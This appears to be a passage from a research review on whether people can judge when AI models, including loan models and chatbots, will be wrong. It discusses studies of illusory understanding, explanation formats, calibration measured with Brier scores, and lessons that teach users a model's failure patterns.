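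Showing the loan officer the model's limitations before she needs its advice may be the most promising remedy. He and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chiang and Yin in which a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced overreliance. Participants in their own study could ask why the model had made a recommendation, but none of the available explanations showed how often it had been wrong about similar applicants. An agent with a function like TalkToModel's "mistakes" command could provide that information, and an experiment could test whether people who see it reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice.

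## How far people's sense of understanding departs from their test results

He et al. suspected that their GPT-4 agent gave people an illusion of understanding, but they didn't measure it. Measuring it requires self-ratings and test scores from the same people. The two can disagree in three ways. People may rate their understanding too high on average, their ratings may be unrelated to their scores, or their ratings may favour the wrong type of explanation. Papers often treat these as the same problem, but any of them can occur without the others.

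Suppose three loan officers estimate how many of a model's outputs they can predict, and then take a test.

| Invented figures | Officer 1 | Officer 2 | Officer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Estimates that are too high | 60% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimates unrelated to scores | 55% | 40% | 55% | 50% |

The bank can still tell which officer knows the model best if every estimate is 20 points too high, but not if the estimates are unrelated to the scores, even if their average is right. Similarly, if a chat and a dashboard inflate people's ratings by the same amount, the ratings still show which one teaches more. If only the chat inflates them, people may rate it higher even when it taught them less.

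### From zippers to loan models

*Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, studied people's knowledge of everyday devices. People learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

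One possible cause is that people who can name the parts of a device think they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the possibility that people feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI. This is especially relevant to conversational systems, since a loan officer who can always ask the software for its reasons may count its answers as her own knowledge.

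Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure to a machine-learning model in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* Participants played private lenders on a website where a random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven attributes. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with attributes shaded red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. The shading came from SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method. Participants could load more requests or enter an invented one to see its prediction.

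Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the attributes and 7 meant knowing their exact effects and how they interact.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
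| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking an eight-question test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their test results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The average drop was about one point. The crowd workers' final ratings were lower than those they gave before seeing any explanations.

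Writing an explanation significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group, who spent more time on it. Taking the test did not lower ratings in either group, so people did not notice how badly they were doing until they saw their results. On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the crowd workers got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. The crowd workers were nevertheless more confident in their answers than the moderated group.

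These results support the claim that ratings are too high on average, if we take people's later ratings as the standard. They don't show how much too high, because no score out of eight corresponds to a rating of 4. The marking was also strict. Six of the questions asked participants to choose among five bands of risk, so a participant who put a 69% risk in the band above 80% got no credit for knowing that it was high. Someone who learned that they had matched the AI on only three of eight requests might have lowered their rating too far.

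*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. A drop in ratings may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of particular gaps. Chromik and colleagues can't separate these two explanations because they had no group that took a test on something else.

Their test also covered only the model's outputs and the risk it assigned to different requests. The researchers sampled right and wrong predictions equally, so the model's predictions were wrong for half of the requests participants saw. But they don't report telling participants who had really defaulted, and the test had no question about whether a prediction was right. Some participants who thought aloud made up rules from a few attributes, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk,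 and missed other attributes that mattered. A loan officer could easily form such a rule and feel that she understood the model.

### Claims of understanding from people who score near chance

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compares people's claims with a known rule. Its 200 participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, and a heat map highlighted where to look. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that it only partly covered the peak or valley. Participants had 20 practice cases with feedback on the AI's answer, then 20 test cases without feedback. Guessing would score 50% on average.

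| Overlap between the heat map and the right place | Average test score | Named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Nobody asked participants whether the heat maps seemed wrong, so we can only infer whether they noticed from their satisfaction ratings. In the group with correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. The 22-point difference between the best and worst heat maps has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 41 points, calculated from those percentages. People probably sensed some of the degradation, even though each person saw only one level of it.

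But participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their test scores. At 70% overlap, their advantage over guessing was about three-quarters smaller than with correct heat maps, while the share who said they understood the AI was only a third smaller. Twenty of the 50 people in that group claimed to understand the AI, although none of them scored above 75% and only four could name the pattern. This comparison of claims with performance is direct evidence that people overrated their understanding. However, a rule can be hard to put into words. Even with correct heat maps, 11 of the 23 people who scored at least 80% failed to name the pattern.

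Participants at 70% overlap had also been wrong in about half of their practice cases, and had seen feedback each time. In Chromik and colleagues' study, by contrast, ratings fell as soon as people saw their results. Perhaps people lower their ratings only when they see a total score, or perhaps people who are right half the time feel they partly understand because they forget that guessing would do as well.

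The experiment also tested whether people who felt they understood more scored higher on the test. In the group shown correct heat maps, the correlations between test scores and five satisfaction ratings ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most of these correlations were close to zero.

At 70% and 55% overlap, the correlations between self-ratings and scores are weak evidence about self-knowledge. On 20 questions with two possible answers, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. The standard deviations in these groups were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so most of the differences between people were luck, which no self-rating could track. At 85% overlap, the standard deviation was 17.9 points, so some people really were better than others, yet most of the correlations were still near zero. This is the best evidence among these studies that ratings can be unrelated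 to scores, but 51 people are too few to rule out a true correlation of up to about 0.28.

The simulated AI was always right, so these results don't concern errors. The researchers propose a later study that would vary the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. If a model has learned a false pattern, an accurate explanation would show people that pattern, but it is not yet known whether they would recognise it as a mistake.

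### When an expert answers the questions

Conversation can raise both people's ratings of their own understanding and their test scores. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), 120 university students and staff tried to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three classifiers gave the same answer for each of five images, so participants had to choose by comparing the explanations. Some saw explanations from LIME, and others saw heat maps from Grad-CAM. Half the participants then discussed an example explanation in a text chat, while the other half studied the same material alone for 15 minutes. Afterward, everyone repeated the test and the self-ratings.

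| | Right choices, before and after | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38%, 53% | 4.03, 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37%, 40% | 4.57, 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82%, 92% | 4.17, 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81%, 79% | 4.07, 4.40 |

People rated their understanding higher after conversation than after reading, which matched their test results. But their ratings did not reflect a much larger difference between the two explanation methods. Before the session, people with Grad-CAM made more than twice as many right choices as people with LIME, but rated their understanding about the same. Conversation then raised average ratings by about 1.3 points with both methods, although people ended up choosing correctly 53% of the time with one and 92% with the other. In the study by Mindlin and colleagues, the ratings also did not show the menu's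 advantage.

The wording of the rating question may explain part of this. Participants rated how well they understood the explanations, and people can use a heat map without knowing how it works. Several people thought Grad-CAM's heat maps showed real heat, and one asked how the system could measure heat in a photograph. Someone who believed this could still choose the classifier whose map covered the cat and not the background.

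Several conditions in this study favoured conversation. Participants believed they were talking to an AI system, but they were talking to a human expert, who can work out what a confused question means and is unlikely to invent an answer. The experts may also have known how to score well on the test, and a remark that good classifiers look at several parts of an animal would have helped with every image. The researchers also picked images for which the best classifier had the most sensible explanation. When a poor model's explanations look sensible, understanding them better might not help people choose. Finally, the comparison group had no written answers to common questions, unlike the one in the bike-rental study.

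*Conversational Explanations* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, replaced the expert with a language model trained on conversations about explanations. The study divided sixty people into three groups, which used the trained model, used an untrained version or read alone. The group with the trained model made the most accurate choices, so the benefit may not depend on a human expert. But the study also divided participants among four explanation methods, which left only five people in each combination of group and method.

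Neither study asked people to predict errors on particular images, and participants in the first study rarely asked about such errors. They asked the experts 397 questions, of which 68 were about the uses, performance and limits of machine learning. Most of the others were about basic concepts or how the explanation methods work.

### The explanation people prefer

People can also prefer the explanation that is worse at exposing errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right on 75% of the plates, recommended an answer. For half of the plates, it explained the answer by example, showing four plates presented as similar. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients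 it had identified. Sixty-five people saw both types of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Chose this one as more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Preferred this one | 37% | 63% |

People preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they rejected more of the AI's mistakes when they saw photographs of similar plates. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a mistake that is easy to see next to four photographs of fries. The participants probably needed this kind of help, since a separate group without AI got only 46% of the answers right.

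This is the clearest evidence that people can rank explanations wrongly, but it covers only preference, trust and helpfulness. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation, so the study doesn't show that people thought they understood the AI better with ingredient lists.

Whether the preference was a mistake also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with similar plates as with ingredient lists. On the averages in the table, people scored 15 points higher with similar plates when the AI was wrong and three points lower when it was right, so similar plates would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 83% of the time. If the AI were right on 90% of plates, people would score about one point higher with ingredient lists, though this estimate relies on the three-point difference, which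 could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 183 other people predicted what the AI would decide. Buçinca and colleagues call this a "proxy task", meaning a substitute for the real decision. The page showed the AI's explanation and the true fat content, so everyone knew the correct answer. Anyone who predicted a different answer was therefore predicting that the AI would make an error. This comes close to testing whether people can predict the AI's errors, although Buçinca and colleagues don't describe it that way.

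Participants predicted 64% of the decisions correctly with either type of explanation. They got about 40% right in the cases where the AI had misread the plate. If the AI's decision was wrong in all of those cases, people predicted about 40% of its errors and expected an error in about 28% of the cases it got right. Someone who always expected the AI to be correct would have scored 75%. About half the time, participants said that the wrong examples or ingredients were appropriate, so many of them did not notice the evidence of a mistake.

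Most people in this experiment preferred the similar plates, the reverse of the result when people made the decisions themselves. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, so they favour the type that takes less thought, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore an explanation that looks like too much work and trust the AI. Whatever the reason, researchers who ask people which explanation they prefer can get opposite answers depending on the task.

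### Asking for the chance of failure

None of these studies compares how well people think they can foresee a model's errors with how well they actually do. Chromik and colleagues came closest when they asked people to rate their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. But those ratings were about matching the model's output, and "very confident" doesn't correspond to a specific accuracy that researchers can check against results.

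A study could instead ask people for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the model will be wrong on each new case. If $p_i$ is the stated probability for case $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when the model turns out to be wrong and 0 when it is right, the standard measure is the Brier score, which forecasters use for predictions of rain:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. People can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If someone believes that the chance of failure is $q$ but says $p$, the score they should expect on that case is

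$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Researchers can therefore pay people according to their scores without giving them a reason to misstate their beliefs.

The stated probabilities also reveal how well people think they are doing. Someone who says $p_i$ and means it should expect a score of $p_i(1-p_i)$ on that case. Averaging this over all cases gives a measure of perceived understanding in the same units as the test result. Here are four people who judge 100 cases, 20 of which the model gets wrong:

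| Invented figures | Stated chance of failure | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusts the model | 0% on every case | 0 | 0.200 |
| Knows only the error rate | 20% on every case | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Recognises some errors, overconfident | 90% on 35 cases, 10% on the rest | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Recognises some errors, realistic | about 43% on the same 35 cases, 8% on the rest | 0.132 | 0.132 |

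The last two people know the same things about the model, since both suspect the same 35 cases as Person B in the earlier example. The model is wrong on 15 of those cases (43%). The overconfident person still scores worse than someone who knows only the overall error rate, because 20 of the 35 warnings are false alarms. A test that allowed only "right" or "wrong" as answers would not show what the realistic person knows. That person sees a 43% chance of error in the suspected cases, which is less than half, and so would answer "right" on every case, as would someone who always trusts the model.

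With each person's expected and actual scores, researchers could measure all three kinds of gap. If actual scores are worse than expected scores on average, people are overconfident. The correlation between the two scores across people shows whether those who expect to do better actually do. Comparing the average expected and actual scores for a chat, a dashboard and a written report shows whether people do best with the format they expect to do best with.

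Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment would need few changes. Participants could give a percentage instead of saying whether the model would be right. For someone who always says 20%, chance typically shifts the difference between actual and expected scores by about 0.03 over the 50 test cases. A gap of 0.12, like the overconfident person's, would therefore be detectable in a single participant, while smaller gaps would show up only in group averages. Researchers would also have to tell participants roughly how often the model fails, or let them learn it through practice, because otherwise a wrong guess about the error rate would look like overconfidence.

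Researchers could test He and colleagues' suspicion about the GPT-4 agent by randomly assigning people to question such an agent or read a written report before giving their probabilities. If people who questioned the agent expected better scores than those who read the report but got worse ones, the agent would have created an illusion of understanding the model's errors.

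## Predicting a chatbot's errors from conversations with it

In He and colleagues' study, a GPT-4 agent talked about a separate loan model. Most people who use a language model, however, have to judge the same model that answers them. Every exchange is therefore an example of what the model gets right or wrong, provided the user can tell which.

Suppose the loan officer starts asking a chatbot about lending rules and tax. She can guard against its mistakes before asking, by judging that the chatbot is a poor choice for the question, or after reading the answer, by not believing it. Researchers have studied both decisions, but mostly with single questions rather than long conversations.

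### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these revisions on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

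Seeing the model's answer to one question usually didn't change how people expected it to do on another, because most randomly chosen pairs of questions seemed unrelated. The researchers therefore trained BERT to predict which pairs would change people's expectations, and used more of those. According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer changes people's expectations about another question 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a right answer. People who see the model make a mistake in chemistry doubt it on metabolism, but seeing it correctly answer a question about a television sitcom doesn't change their expectations about its arithmetic.

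These habits work well for judging people. Someone who can answer college physics questions can almost certainly do elementary maths, but a language model that can do the first may fail at the second. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one problem but failed on another with nearly the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. Newer models may no longer make these particular mistakes, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) still found that changing a single word could make both language models and people more or less accurate on a problem.

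If people choose where to use a model, a better model can perform worse in practice. Let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h(x \mid f)$ be the share of a person's questions to that model that are question $x$. The model's accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with the easier single-variable ones. If she asks it equal numbers of each kind of question, it gets two-thirds right. She uses the weaker model only for arithmetic, so all the answers she gets from it are correct.

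To look for this effect, the researchers scored eight real models using $b$, the chance of success that people would expect. A right answer earns $b$ and a wrong one earns $\alpha(1-b)$, so a large $\alpha$ puts more weight on doubting wrong answers. Setting $\alpha = 99$ corresponds to someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right.

| Score by how sure the user must be | 50% | 90% | 99% |
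|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scores best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence. But at 99% the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, the sample was 500 pairs of questions, and the table gives no margins of error. The score at 99% depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's ability to answer the questions it gets wrong. With every model they would doubt it too little, expecting roughly a 60% chance of a correct answer.

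These expectations are also BERT's estimates, not real users' choices. BERT received the two questions and whether the first answer was right, but not which model had answered. GPT-4 can still score worse than Alpaca because it gets more of the first questions right, which raises expectations for the next one. It may also get questions wrong that people expect any good model to answer correctly. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require people who know which model they are using and choose their own questions.

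### Judging an answer after reading it

After asking a question, a user can look for signs of a mistake in the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

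To measure how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right answer had the higher rating. Random ratings would give 50%.

| Right answer rated higher | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

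Participants did only slightly better than chance, although the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong. The models are old, but this gap is large and appears with all three. Participants had little knowledge of their own to draw on. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

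People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because the researchers included many on which the models had low confidence. With these questions included, GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%, so someone used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally guess too high. The comparison of pairs avoids this problem because it depends only on which answers people rate higher.

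In a second experiment, 179 other people saw answers that varied in length and in how much doubt they expressed. People trusted an answer much less if it began with "I am not sure", and they trusted long explanations more than short ones. The extra length didn't help them spot mistakes. With long explanations, they rated the right answer higher in 54% of pairs, compared with 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement such as "I am somewhat sure".

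Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is a reasonable estimate because the researchers had balanced the wording across questions, but nobody used a chatbot that worked this way. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. Matching the wording to the model's confidence also can't reveal mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

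### Whether an explanation predicts the next answer

A chatbot's explanation might help with later questions if it describes a rule that the model really follows. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested this with a version of counterfactual simulation for explanations written in ordinary language. They call the property "counterfactual simulatability". One of their items works as follows:

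1. GPT-4 answers yes to the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon.
2. A language model writes related questions, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. A person infers from the explanation that GPT-4 will answer yes again.
4. The researchers put the new question to GPT-4, which answers no.

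An explanation's precision is the share of related questions on which the person's inference matches the model's answer. If $C^*$ is the set of questions that the explanation settles, $h(x')$ is the inferred answer and $o_{x'}$ is the real one, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was between 77% and 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. About four in ten of the generated questions didn't count because the explanation didn't imply an answer to them. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did as well on the related ones, someone who ignored the explanation and always predicted the true answer, like Person A in the first example, would score about the same. Chen and colleagues didn't test predictions made without explanations, so they couldn't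 rule this out.

Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02). The Casablanca explanation is sensible and factually correct, yet it leads people to expect the wrong answer about pork belly.

The test measures whether people can predict outputs, not errors. Still, the two answers about Casablanca are hard to reconcile, so at least one is probably wrong. The loan officer could find an error in tax advice in the same way, without knowing any tax law, by asking a related question and checking whether the answers are consistent. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether users do this or notice when the answers conflict.

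Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline by having 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to related yes-or-no questions both with and without its explanation. With the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If we treat the roughly 700 predictions in each condition as independent, the 95% interval for the accuracy gain runs from about −3 to 7 points, so the explanations may not have improved accuracy at all.

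Results varied by type of question. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original, people were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it. Both figures are below chance, so people had a definite but wrong idea of how GPT-4 would respond. Their written comments show how explanations could help or mislead. One participant used a remark about free school lunches to answer a follow-up about who is guaranteed lunch. Another took a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, though the explanation didn't settle that.

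### When a language model stands in for the person

The abstract of that paper states that explanations consistently improve predictions by both people and language models, but the results support this much more strongly for the language models. Explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. These averages cover explanations from three models, whereas people saw only GPT-4's. The judges could also decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. On questions that people also answered, a judge's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time.

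Chen and colleagues found GPT-4 to be a good substitute for human judges. On the general-knowledge questions, its agreement with people was 0.49, and people's agreement with each other was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But those people had passed a qualification test and followed written rules about what an explanation logically implies, whereas Hong and Roth's participants just guessed what the "robot" would say. A language model that imitates trained annotators well may still imitate ordinary users badly.

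In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used GPT-5 mini instead of human observers to predict how three small language models would answer the second of two questions about a Wikipedia passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning about the first question improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, while seeing a justification written after the answer improved them by only 3 to 4 points. The two kinds of explanation had performed about equally in the earlier studies, so the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may depend on the task.

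Much of this advantage was not specific to the model. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over. The reasoning probably helped the judge understand the passage, which is useful for predicting any competent reader's answers. An observer trying to predict one model's particular mistakes needs the part of the benefit that is specific to that model.

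### Teaching people where a chatbot fails

A more direct approach is to tell people what the model gets wrong. Mozannar and other colleagues tried this with a language model in 2023, but it didn't improve people's answers. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why. One possibility was that the errors had no describable pattern.

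They sorted questions by existing labels, such as school subject or type of maths problem, and calculated two figures for each group $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in } G}{\text{all errors}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors in } G}{\text{correct answers in } G}$$

They treated a group as worth teaching if the model got at least one question in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

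| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school maths | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 11.2% |

Describable failure modes exist, but they don't always make good lessons. In the maths part of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, every subject qualified as a failure mode, so the lesson is not to use GPT-3.5-turbo for maths. For GPT-4o, almost nine-tenths of the errors fell outside the one pattern, so a user who learned it perfectly would still meet them. At an error ratio of exactly 0.5, someone who avoids the whole group gives up two correct answers for every error avoided.

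Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover these groups, using a language model to rate each match from 1 to 5. The simplest method, which was to give GPT-4o the wrongly answered questions and ask what they have in common, worked best and in most cases scored between 3 and 4.5. The clustering method behind the 2023 lessons never scored above 3.25. A score of 3 usually meant that the description had left out something important.

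These scores measure whether a method finds the known patterns, with no penalty for adding false ones. This matters because the winning method used only mistakes, with no correct cases for comparison. A method that compared right and wrong answers scored lower in most tests, but the scores can't show whether its descriptions were true more often than the winner's.

One of these tests comes close to asking a chatbot about its own weaknesses. GPT-4o described its own errors in school maths from a list of them, and scored 3 out of 5 on the single known pattern, or 3.67 when it also saw the reasoning behind the wrong answers. A chatbot has no such list when a user asks what it is bad at, and neither this study nor the work on model confidence tested whether its answer is accurate in that case.

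Twenty people learned descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses. Before and after the lesson, they said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, without seeing its answers. The researchers scored these choices against whether the AI was right, which makes the test close to error prediction. Eighteen of the 20 people improved. The average gain was 11 points among those with graduate training in computer science and 20 points among the others.

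That is encouraging, but everyone saw the same 20 questions twice, and the paper describes no comparison group that repeated the questions without a lesson. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the failure patterns taught, which applying those patterns can't directly explain. People may have changed how willing they were to use the AI in general, or become less likely to choose "uncertain" as their answer. Accuracy fell on some subjects, from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied the patterns to questions that didn't fit them.

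The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried crowd workers, but after running a pilot and rewriting the instructions, they believed only two of six had understood the task. The lesson might therefore work less well for the general public, even though participants with less technical training gained more in this study.

### Why ordinary use teaches so little

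Outside an experiment, users have to collect their own examples, and they often don't find out whether an answer was right. People tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so the mistakes they notice are mostly on subjects they know well. This can reverse their impression of where the chatbot is weak:

| Invented figures | Questions asked | Wrong answers | Mistakes the officer notices | Error rate as she sees it |
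|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending rules, which she knows | 100 | 5 | 4 | 4% |
| Tax, which she doesn't know | 100 | 20 | 2 | 2% |

The chatbot is four times as likely to be wrong about tax as about lending, but she would conclude that it is better at tax. If a model's error rate is $e$ and the user notices a share $d$ of its errors, the error rate she sees is $e \times d$, which depends on her own knowledge as much as on the model's.

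The evidence for this problem is indirect. Steyvers and colleagues' participants could rarely correct a model's answer, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that feedback helps people predict the errors of a model that answers questions about photographs. None of the chatbot studies above randomly gave some users the true answers over a series of conversations and withheld them from others.

Researchers have tested more directly whether wording hides mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations and found that longer ones raised people's confidence without helping them detect errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Neither result shows what happens after months of use, when people may have learned to discount a confident tone.

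The third difficulty is that companies replace their models, perhaps before users have learned how the old ones behave. GPT-3.5-turbo had five weak areas in school maths, while GPT-4o had only one area that bad. Someone who had memorised the five would have avoided GPT-4o on problems it usually got right. Stringham and colleagues taught people about only one model, and none of these studies tested whether users notice when a model changes or how quickly they drop an old rule.
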